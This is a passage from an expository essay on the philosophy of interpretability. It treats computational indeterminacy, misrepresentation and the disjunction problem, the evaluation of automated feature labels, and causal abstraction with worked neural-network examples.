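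The averaging unit is a harder case. Ma and Kanai accept that researchers have to choose how to divide up a system's states, but argue that such a choice, unlike a label, can be wrong about the system, and that experiments can show this. In a neural network, we can often check what the next layer responds to. If the averaging unit feeds a unit that computes max(0, m − ½), that unit gives 0 whether *m* is 0 or ½, so it makes sense to group those two values. If it feeds one that computes max(0, 1 − 2m), it makes sense to group ½ with 1, since both give 0. A network may contain both later units, and then each grouping correctly describes one use of the averaging unit. The weights explain both uses without any appeal to content, but they don't single out one grouping as *the* computation. Ma and Kanai say they have no principle internal to the system for making this choice.

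Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe cases in which there is no fact of the matter about which of several functions a system computes. Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, accommodates such cases by treating a system's computation as determinate relative to a *labelling scheme*, a way of regarding the system as a computer. Different schemes may yield different computations. Interpretability researchers can specify the labelling scheme they are using without settling the philosophical dispute. For example, "this unit computes AND" is incomplete without "with high as 1". The completed statement makes the same claim about the unit as "this unit computes OR, with high as 0".

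### Comparing interpretations by their implementations

Sun and Toneva propose a formal criterion that applies to whole networks. They call a model an *implementation* of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes the model. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. For example, "separate the positive and negative parts, then add them" and "square the input, then take the square root" are not equivalent, because the small absolute-value network implements only the first.

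This criterion works only at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two models with the same outputs always share an interpretation, because each can be described as a single step from input to output. Equivalence would then mean only that the models behave alike. In the same proof, they construct a network that runs two circuits side by side and averages their outputs, so that each circuit correctly describes the combined network. One network can therefore implement two different algorithms, so finding a shared implementation does not show that two interpretations are equivalent.

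The AND/OR example shows that whether two interpretations count as the same also depends on the permitted *alignment maps*, the functions that map network states to an algorithm's variables. Suppose the unit from the table is deep inside a larger network. If researchers may read its high state as either 1 or 0, with the low state as the other value, every network that implements the AND description also implements the OR description, so the two are equivalent. The descriptions differ if researchers must read high as 1. How freely researchers may choose these maps is a problem for the theory of causal abstraction.

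Sun and Toneva also define degrees of equivalence. The distance *D* between two interpretations is the greatest distance that any implementation of one would have to move to reach the nearest implementation of the other. Researchers can't list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva relate *D* to something measurable, the distance *d* between two models' internal representations. This distance is small when a linear map can turn each model's activations into the other's. Under several assumptions, they prove that

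(d − s) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + s.

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ among themselves. *L* measures how much the representations change when the circuit changes slightly, ω measures how much information about the circuit they lose, and *s* allows for differences in the models' outputs and for imperfect links between representations and outputs. The left side implies that very different representations rule out close equivalence. The right side implies that similar representations are good evidence of equivalence only when κ₁ and κ₂ are small. A vague interpretation such as "returns the absolute value" has many dissimilar implementations, so similar representations are weak evidence that another interpretation is equivalent to it.

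Their algorithm, called *Congruity*, compares two models without first interpreting either. It runs as follows.

1. Make a variant of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. The variant should therefore have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether the first model's representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second model, and score 1 if they are. Do the same for the second model.
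3. Repeat this *n* times, add up the scores to get *s*, and return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the result is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the result is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates without sorting. They then produced 100 transformers for each procedure, each with two to six layers and at least 96% accuracy. Pairs of models with the same procedure had high Congruity. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting model and one duplicate-finding model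 averaged 0.01. The 0.43 average suggests that Congruity also detects partial similarity between algorithms.

The next test used the IOI task and language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia family, a set of open models in several sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. If this holds up, a researcher could study the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to Pythia-2.8B, which takes far more computation to analyse.

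This is weaker evidence than the list experiment, because models in one family also share training data and design, either of which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed. The list experiment largely avoids this problem because it varied the architecture while keeping the procedure fixed. In the IOI test, Pythia-160M was also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva do not know why.

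Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, identifying parts of speech and predicting the next word or punctuation mark in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all predictions. It was about the same for articles and prepositions, but significantly higher for closing brackets and for marks that end a sentence, such as full stops. They had expected this, because predicting these marks seems to depend more on grammar than on meaning. The medium-sized effect suggests that the two processes overlap, but not that they are the same.

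Congruity can show that two models share an interpretation, but not what that interpretation is, so someone still has to interpret at least one of the models.

### Labels that fit the parts

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, set a condition on such descriptions. They separate a model's *syntax*, meaning its parts and how they connect, from its *semantics*, meaning the functions that the parts compute. "Semantics" here has nothing to do with what a state represents in the outside world. For a part *f*, let ⟦f⟧ be the function it computes. A *compositional interpretation* consists of a map I_S that assigns explanations to parts and a map I_C that assigns explanations to functions, and the two must agree:

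I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧).

A part must have the same label that we would give to the function it computes. In the small network, h₂ computes max(0, −x), so a suitable label is "the size of a negative input", not "the size of a positive input".

Two parts that compute the same function must therefore receive the same explanation. "Head 5.5" can identify a part but can't explain it, because an identical head elsewhere would have a different name. If one network contains two copies of the unit from the table, we can't interpret one as AND and the other as OR. A defender of the semantic view might object that the two copies could do different jobs, as the gate does in Shagrir's two arms. Gauderis and colleagues could treat that as a difference in how the copies connect to everything else, which belongs to the syntax.

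Agreement between labels and functions isn't enough to make an interpretation informative. Gauderis and colleagues point out that one could label every part "a mathematical function" and satisfy the condition. They therefore add *compositional faithfulness*, which requires that someone could reconstruct what each part does from its explanation. If R turns an explanation back into a function and *d* measures the difference between two functions, then for every part *f*

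d(⟦f⟧, R(I_S(f))) ≤ ε,

where ε is the error that the user is willing to accept. If the reconstruction is exact for every part, combining the parts also recovers the behaviour of the whole model. With a tolerance above zero, small errors in the parts could add up, so one should check the whole as well.

The label "AND" fails this requirement by itself, since a reader can't tell whether the unit's output is high only when both inputs are high, or low only when both are low. "AND, with high as 1" and "OR, with high as 0" both meet the requirement, and a reader would recover the same function from either, so by this standard they are one interpretation in two notations. "Head 5.5" and "induction head" are not the same interpretation, because only the second gives any information about what the head computes.

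Among explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. This preference can be a reason to choose one notation over another when both are correct. If high means 1 everywhere else in an account of the network, describing this unit as an AND gate is shorter, because describing it as an OR gate requires reversing the labels on its inputs and output. Gauderis and colleagues add that an explanation's complexity depends on its user's goals and abilities.

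## What makes an internal state stand for something?

A researcher can know exactly how a unit responds to its inputs without knowing what its states stand for, if they stand for anything. Suppose someone studying an image classifier concludes that a pattern of activations stands for the presence of a horse. A list of the pictures that produce the pattern can't establish this by itself, because it may include other animals that the network mistook for horses.

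### Information, use and misrepresentation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

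She regards these as components that many philosophical theories share, not as a strict definition. For each one, she describes a test that uses probes, sometimes with interventions.

For Information, she measures how much the activations *h* reduce uncertainty about the property *Z*:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a probe predicts the property well on new inputs, little uncertainty remains. This condition is easy to meet. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but only the information about the streets helps people find their way.

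To test Use, a researcher removes the information about the property, leaves other information intact, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model relies on the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two verbs closer to 50% each. If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it still distinguishes singular from plural, and the intervention has probably damaged something else.

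The test for Misrepresentation corrects the information instead of removing it. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until part-of-speech probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping the outputs of other probes about the same. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports the researcher's suspicion.

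Yetman accepts conditions much like Information and Use but leaves out Misrepresentation. Harding includes it partly because misrepresentation should help explain a network's failures. Yetman replies that success and failure also depend on how a system uses a representation. A driver who consistently reads an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map of Toronto that is wrong about all the other streets. These examples show that a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. They don't show that a representation could be incapable of error, since the second map still misrepresents most of the city.

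### A horse state that responds to some cows

Suppose the classifier state that we think stands for horses is active for 95 of 100 pictures of horses and 5 of 100 pictures of cows at night. If we label it "horse", we predict its activity wrongly for ten pictures: the five of horses where it is inactive and the five of cows where it is active.

The label "horse or cow at night" does much worse, because it predicts activity on every picture. But if the five missed horses are the only horses lying down, and the five cows are the only cows whose horns are hidden, a disjunction that mentions these details makes no errors.

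| Label | Errors in 200 pictures | Information the state carries about it |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 10 | 0.71 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 100 | 0 bits |
| Horse not lying down, or cow at night with hidden horns | 0 | 1 bit |

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a state stood for whatever it carried the most information about, this one would stand for the long disjunction and be right about all 200 pictures. Yet we would naturally say that the network mistakes five cows for horses. So the label that best predicts the activations may be wrong about what the state stands for. The figures don't prove that "horse" is right either, because they are the same whether the state stands for horses and is sometimes wrong or stands for the disjunction and is always right.

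Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, a name from Jerry Fodor's 1984 work. The LessWrong dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies it to interpretability. John, one of the two speakers, points out that a researcher could find the state that really represents horses and conclude that it is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, when it represents only horses and is sometimes wrong.

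### Three kinds of theory

*Informational* theories start from natural signs, such as smoke that means fire or tree rings that show a tree's age. Dennis Stampe developed an early version in 1977, and Fred Dretske developed another in 1981. In the crudest version, a state represents whatever causes it. This makes error impossible, because any cow that activates the horse state becomes part of what the state represents. Dretske's notion of *indication* is stricter. A state indicates horses only if the probability of a horse, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. In the example the probability is 0.95, so the state doesn't indicate horses, although it does indicate the long disjunction.

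One could say that a state stands only for what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two of Fodor's objections to this proposal. Even if only horses activate the state in good light, its content might be "horse in good light" and not "horse". And even if its content is "horse" in good light, it could be "horse or cow" in the dark.

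Fodor's own solution is *asymmetric dependence*, meaning that cows activate the state only because horses do. If horses stopped activating it, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses would still activate it. Researchers could try to test this on a network by disabling its response to horses and checking its response to cows, then doing the reverse. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that an electrode could produce a brain state directly, whether or not the things that state stands for could produce it. Researchers do the equivalent to a network when they set an activation by hand, so the activation has a cause that doesn't depend on horses.

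*Teleological* theories appeal to functions. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive, and it keeps that function even when it stops beating. Its thumping noise is a side effect. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau both published theories of this kind in 1984, and Dretske adopted one in 1986. These theories allow for error, because a state with the function of registering horses malfunctions when it responds to a cow. In the dialogue, John suggests that training could give a network's states functions, as natural selection gives hearts theirs. Researchers would then need to find out what training optimised a state to do, as well as what it does. John is not sure this approach is right, but thinks it at least addresses error, which purely correlational methods do not.

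A state's exact function can be hard to determine. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, this is a misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria found the sediment by following the field, so selection favoured indicating either one.

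Fodor raised a similar problem for functions that come from learning. Suppose a teacher trains a student to recognise dogs, and the student later mistakes a fox for a dog. The fox would have caused the same response during training, so the student may just as well have learned to recognise "dog or fox". Only the teacher's intentions seem able to rule this out, but those intentions already have content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

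For a classifier, the training data can supply part of an answer. If the data included correctly labelled pictures of cows at night, training penalised the network for answering "horse" to them. If it didn't, Fodor's objection applies in full. Even with those pictures, training penalises the network's answers and not the state directly, so it could preserve a state that responds to horses and some cows if later layers could tell them apart. Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained to predict text. Steve, the other speaker in the dialogue, notes that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting text well, so the falsehood is an error only by our standards.

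*Causal-role* theories, also called conceptual-role theories, define a state's content by its connections to other states and to behaviour. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended versions of this view in the 1980s. A commenter on the dialogue proposes a similar test, based on what the observer predicts after identifying the animal. If the observer confidently expects a flashlight to reveal a horse and it reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer considers brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may be the right description of the state.

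But if a state's causal role consists of everything the state is disposed to do, then responding to the five cows is part of that role and cannot be a malfunction. Some causal-role theorists therefore appeal to a state's *normal* role, but then have to explain what makes a role normal, perhaps in terms of functions. Millikan combines the two approaches by looking at the systems that use a representation. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls, whose content depends on how the monkeys that hear them behave. Roughly, a call stands for the circumstance in which that behaviour would help them survive.

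### Does error require a less exact account?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that the possibility of misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some less accurate accounts of a network to more accurate ones. Their example is a task with two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this task has three steps:

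1. Set B₁ to 1 if the shapes are the same, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the faces have the same expression, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂, and "no" otherwise.

B₂ meets all three of Harding's conditions. Its value tracks whether the expressions match, and the answer depends on that value. B₂ can also be wrong, since someone could set it to 0 while both faces are smiling. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a part of a network that plays B₂'s causal role has the same content.

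Now suppose a network follows this algorithm except on one pair of different faces. On that pair it enters the state it normally enters for matching faces, and gives the wrong answer. If that state stands for B₂, the network seems to misrepresent the faces as matching. But we could replace B₂ with a variable B₂* that is 1 if the faces match *or* if they are that particular pair. The new algorithm describes the network perfectly, and by definition B₂* has the correct value even for the exceptional pair. To say that the network misrepresents the faces, we seem to need a reason to prefer the original algorithm, although it fits less well. This is the disjunction problem again, with B₂ in place of "horse" and B₂* in place of the long label.

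Geiger and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct the network towards the original algorithm. The original is also simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better. For example, a child who has learned the original algorithm's general way of comparing expressions should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces.

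Failure to generalise is a good reason to reject a disjunction that only lists accidents. If the five cows that activate the horse state have nothing in common, listing them won't help predict what the state will do on new pictures, whereas "horse" should still be right about 95% of the time. But if cows with hidden horns always activate the state, "horse or cow with hidden horns" will predict its response to new pictures better than "horse" will. Choosing the label that predicts best then means choosing one under which the state is never wrong, even though it makes a systematic mistake that researchers would want to know about.

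However, a more exact account of the mechanism doesn't have to remove the error. On the exceptional pair, the algorithm with B₂* still gives the wrong answer, and changing B₂* from 1 to 0 corrects the answer. Harding uses the same kind of correction to test for misrepresentation. A researcher can therefore accept that B₂* describes exactly when the state occurs and still hold that the state stands for matching faces, because the last step gives the right answer only if the state tracks matching faces.

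So the researcher needs a standard for correct answers, but may not need a less exact account of the mechanism. Harding supplies the standard by stipulating the task. Anyone who claims that the network can be wrong by a standard of its own, rather than one the researcher chose, still has to explain where that standard comes from, as teleological theories try to do.

We can apply the same test to the horse state by switching it off for the five cows. If the classifier's answer changes from "horse" to "cow", this supports the label "horse". If the classifier already answered "cow" before the switch, because later layers used other information to tell the animals apart, there was no wrong answer to explain and the case for the disjunctive label is stronger.

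### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. O. Quine gave an example of a different kind of indeterminacy in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", since all three are present whenever one is. A comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* makes the same point about informational and teleological theories. The relations that are supposed to make a mental state stand for cows also hold between that state and undetached cow parts.

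By the same reasoning, "horse" and "undetached horse part" make the same ten errors on the 200 pictures, and no new picture could distinguish them. Finding a later state that counts may not help either. A picture of two horses contains many more than two horse parts, but Quine argued that we can reinterpret the counting as well, so that "two" counts the wholes that the parts belong to.

This matters for a theory of meaning but makes little difference to interpretability. Like the AND and OR descriptions of a single gate, the two labels imply the same activations and effects if we adjust the rest of the account to match. Researchers can therefore choose "horse" because readers will find it easier to use. Ease of use can't settle the choice between "horse" and the long disjunction, because those labels imply different responses to a cow with hidden horns.

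### Testing written labels from both sides

Language models can contain millions of features (here, neurons or directions in activation space), so researchers use other language models to label them. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 using texts that activated each neuron. They scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. That same year, Huang and colleagues examined how neurons labeled this way affected the model's output, and found that they lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

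One of these two studies tested whether a label predicts when a feature is active, and the other tested whether it predicts what the feature causes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested both on thousands of features from four language models. *FADE* (2025) proposes a framework that combines the two kinds of measure.

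In the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model being studied continued short prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen features. Another language model then read the label and picked which of the three sets of continuations the label matched, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

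The usual method, which bases labels on the texts that activate a feature most, did best on the input test. Labels based on the words a feature makes more or less likely did better on the output test. The differences were often large, up to 15–30%. Labels that used both kinds of evidence generally did best, and for Google's Gemma-2 they improved on the best single method by 6–10% on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues that found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions. Researchers therefore can't assume a label describes what a feature does just because it predicts the feature's activations.

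A description of a feature can combine what activates it with how it affects the model's output. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" describes the feature well alone. Together, they suggest that it promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

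Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation. It is unclear whether each of those 13 features stands for one thing that neither label captures.

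The tests are also lenient. To pass the output test, a label only has to match its own feature better than two random features, and even the better labels did so only about 66% of the time for features of the running total of activations and 45–50% of the time for features in MLPs. A label can also pass without being precise. If the horse state belonged to a language model, the labels "horse", "animal" and "horse not lying down, or cow at night with hidden horns" could all pass both tests. To choose among them, researchers would have to test cases where only some of the labels apply, and check whether correcting the state in those cases improves the output.

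Some features appear "dead" because no text in a dataset activates them, but their effects on the output can also help researchers find text that does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this on 1,850 such features from Gemma-2. The texts they generated activated 62% of the features in the residual stream (the running total) but only 9.1% of those in MLPs. Most of the successful prompts contained just one ordinary word or word fragment after the marker that begins a text.

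## What does it mean for an algorithm to match a network's structure?

A claim that a network follows an algorithm concerns several of the network's states and how each depends on the others, whereas the label "horse" concerns only one state. A test of the claim therefore has to cover the dependencies too. It also has to allow for differences that don't matter. For example, the absolute-value network with weights 2 and −2 has doubled activations, but it still separates the positive and negative parts and adds them. The theory of causal abstraction is meant to meet both requirements.

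### Causal models and exact transformations

A *causal model* consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a *mechanism* for each variable, a function that computes its value from other variables. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe the view of causation behind such models, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. An algorithm is also a causal model, with a variable for the result of each step.

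An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Choosing an input counts as an intervention on the input variables. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, L_i the network after intervention *i*, and Run(L_i) the values of all variables in L_i.

To compare the two models, we need a map τ from the network's values to the algorithm's values, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

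τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both sides must give the same values.

For the network with weights 2 and −2, τ halves the hidden activations to give the algorithm's positive part P and negative part N. On the input 5, the hidden units have activations 10 and 0. If we set the second unit to 6, the output is ½ · 10 + ½ · 6 = 8, and τ maps the hidden activations to P = 5 and N = 3. The matching intervention on the algorithm sets N to 3, which also gives 5 + 3 = 8.

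### Constructive abstraction

An exact transformation may mix all the network's variables together. *Constructive abstraction* is stricter. It assigns each variable X of the algorithm its own group of network variables, Π_X, and a map π_X from the values of that group to the values of X. The groups can't overlap, but some network variables may belong to none of them. Together, the maps π_X determine τ:

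τ(v) = the setting in which each X has the value π_X(v restricted to Π_X).

They also determine ω, since fixing a whole group fixes the matching variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if these two maps form an exact transformation.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to three simplifications. We drop the variables that belong to no group, merge each group into one variable, and merge the values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to show why merging values can improve an explanation. A bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet target too.

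Constructive abstraction can still match a network to an algorithm whose steps the network doesn't perform. Treat √(x²) as an algorithm with one intermediate variable, S = x², and assign S to both hidden units of the original absolute-value network, with the alignment map π(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ + h₂)². On the input −3, the units have the activations 0 and 3, so S is 9. If we replace both activations with those for the input 5, the network outputs 5, and so does the algorithm when we set S to 25. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so √(x²) is a constructive abstraction of the network, even though the squaring happens only in π. We can call the formula structurally unfaithful only if we limit which alignment maps are allowed. Allowing only linear maps would be enough, because no weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ equals x² for every x.

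### A network that compares pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger and colleagues) describes a small network that solves the task with two pairs of items. The inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are each 0 or 1. The algorithm is the same as before. It sets B₁ to 1 if x₁ = x₂ and B₂ to 1 if x₃ = x₄, then outputs "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

The first layer of the network has four units:

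u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The second layer also has four:

v₁ = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄), v₂ = max(0, u₃ + u₄ − u₁ − u₂), v₃ = u₁ + u₂, v₄ = u₃ + u₄.

The output is

y = max(0, v₁ + v₂ − 0.99v₃ − 0.99v₄),

and the network answers "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if it is above 0.

The alignment assigns B₁ to the group {u₁, u₂} and B₂ to {u₃, u₄}. B₁ is 1 when u₁ = u₂. At most one of these units can be above zero on any input, so they are equal only when both are 0, which means x₁ = x₂. The same reasoning applies to B₂. The units in the second layer belong to no group.

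For the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), all units in both layers are 0, so y = 0 and the network's answer is "yes". In the algorithm, B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1, so the answer is also "yes".

We now run the network on the same base input, but set u₁ to 1 and u₂ to 0, their values on the source input (1, 0, 0, 0). The first layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second (1, 0, 1, 0). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network answers "no". In the algorithm, B₁ is 0 on the source input. With B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, the algorithm also answers "no".

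We can check all the other interchange interventions at once. Let d₁ = u₁ + u₂ and d₂ = u₃ + u₄. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and the output depends only on these two sums:

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)).

Swapping a group between runs can produce only four combinations.

| d₁ | d₂ | y | Network | B₁ | B₂ | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
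| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network. The two weights of −0.99 have to be negative because if they were +0.99, y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly output "no".

Whether the algorithm matches the network depends on which units we assign to each variable. Suppose we assigned B₁ to u₁ alone. On the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first pair differs, but u₁ is 0, as it is when the pair matches. Copying u₁ from this source into the run on (1, 1, 0, 0) therefore changes nothing, and the network still answers "yes", whereas the algorithm answers "no" when B₁ is copied.

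The match also depends on which interventions we allow. If we set both u₁ and u₂ to 1 in the run on (1, 1, 0, 0), they are equal, so the rule for B₁ would give 1 and the algorithm would answer "yes". But y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network answers "no". No input puts both units above zero, and Geiger and colleagues limit constructive abstraction to interventions that fit what happens in the network on real inputs, so the map for B₁ is undefined on this state. The match can also fail on larger inputs. On (0, 1, 0, 200), both pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes", but y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network answers "no".

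### Changing the variables

A trained network won't necessarily keep each variable of an algorithm in its own group of neurons. Millière and Buckner explain that networks often represent features as directions in activation space that don't line up with individual neurons, so each neuron carries a mixture of features. Swapping a neuron's activation then changes several features at once.

The remedy is to describe the same states with different variables. For example, we can treat the number 47 as one variable or as two digits. Setting the tens digit to 9 gives 97 and leaves the units digit alone, which is an intervention on part of the original variable. A *translation* is a redescription of this kind that loses no information. An algorithm H is an *abstraction-under-translation* of a network L, relative to a class 𝒞 of permitted translations, if

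H is a constructive abstraction of t(L) for some translation t in 𝒞.

We first redescribe the network's states and then group the new variables. In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues propose this as the definition of implementing an algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example in which the translation is a rotation. A network computes AND from two inputs with the hidden units

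h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° and h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°,

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The algorithm copies the inputs into V₁ and V₂ and returns "true" if both are true. Suppose we match V₁ to h₁, run the network on (0, 1), and copy in h₁ from (1, 1). The algorithm now returns "true", because V₁ and V₂ are both true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

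If we rotate the hidden layer back by 20°, the new coordinates are

r₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20° = x₁ and r₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20° = x₂.

Copying r₁ from the run on (1, 1) makes both coordinates 1. The original units h₁ and h₂ are then 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The two tests use the same network and differ only in what is swapped.

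Other translations are harder to accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the pairs task with two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. No variable records whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ equals D₂, so we can define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂", and no information is lost. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But to set B₁ to 0, we have to fix D₁ at 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it is 1 when x₃ and x₄ differ.

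Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, because the translation lets someone control the circuit in every way the algorithm describes. They grant that many people would deny that the circuit solves the task in the same way, but they think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. Unlike the child's method of comparing each pair, a roundabout translation gives little reason to expect success with new items such as arrows. A researcher can exclude the circuit from the start by permitting only rotations, but that restriction needs its own justification.

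### Learning the rotation

The usual measure of how well an algorithm matches a network is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). Researchers choose many pairs of a base and a source input, make matching swaps in the network and the algorithm, and calculate

IIA = (swaps after which the outputs agree) / (all swaps tested).

If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output. The pairs network scores 100% on its 0-and-1 inputs.

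For a trained network, someone still has to find the right rotation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it from examples:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions, *k*, that a variable of the algorithm may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate the layer's activations from both runs.
3. In the base run, replace *k* of the rotated coordinates with those from the source run. Then rotate the activations back and finish the run.
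4. Make the matching swap in the algorithm, and measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat with new inputs.

The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. If R contains the *k* rows of the rotation that pick out the chosen coordinates, step 3 changes the base activations h_b to

h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b),

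where h_s are the source activations. Everything outside the *k* chosen dimensions keeps its base value.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on small three-layer networks they had trained on the pairs task, with random vectors as the objects. The networks answered every question correctly, including those about vectors that were not in the training data. The table gives the best IIA in the first layer for three candidate algorithms. All three solve the task, but they compute different intermediate values. The answers were evenly balanced, so a score near 0.50 is no better than chance.

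| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Nearest neuron alignment | Search over neuron groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The middle column shows results after converting the learned rotation into the closest alignment with individual neurons. The last column is from a search that assigned each variable to a block of adjacent neurons. Both methods scored far below the learned rotation for the algorithm with both comparisons. In the later layers, even the rotation reached only 0.67 and 0.53 for that algorithm, perhaps because the network had already combined the comparisons.

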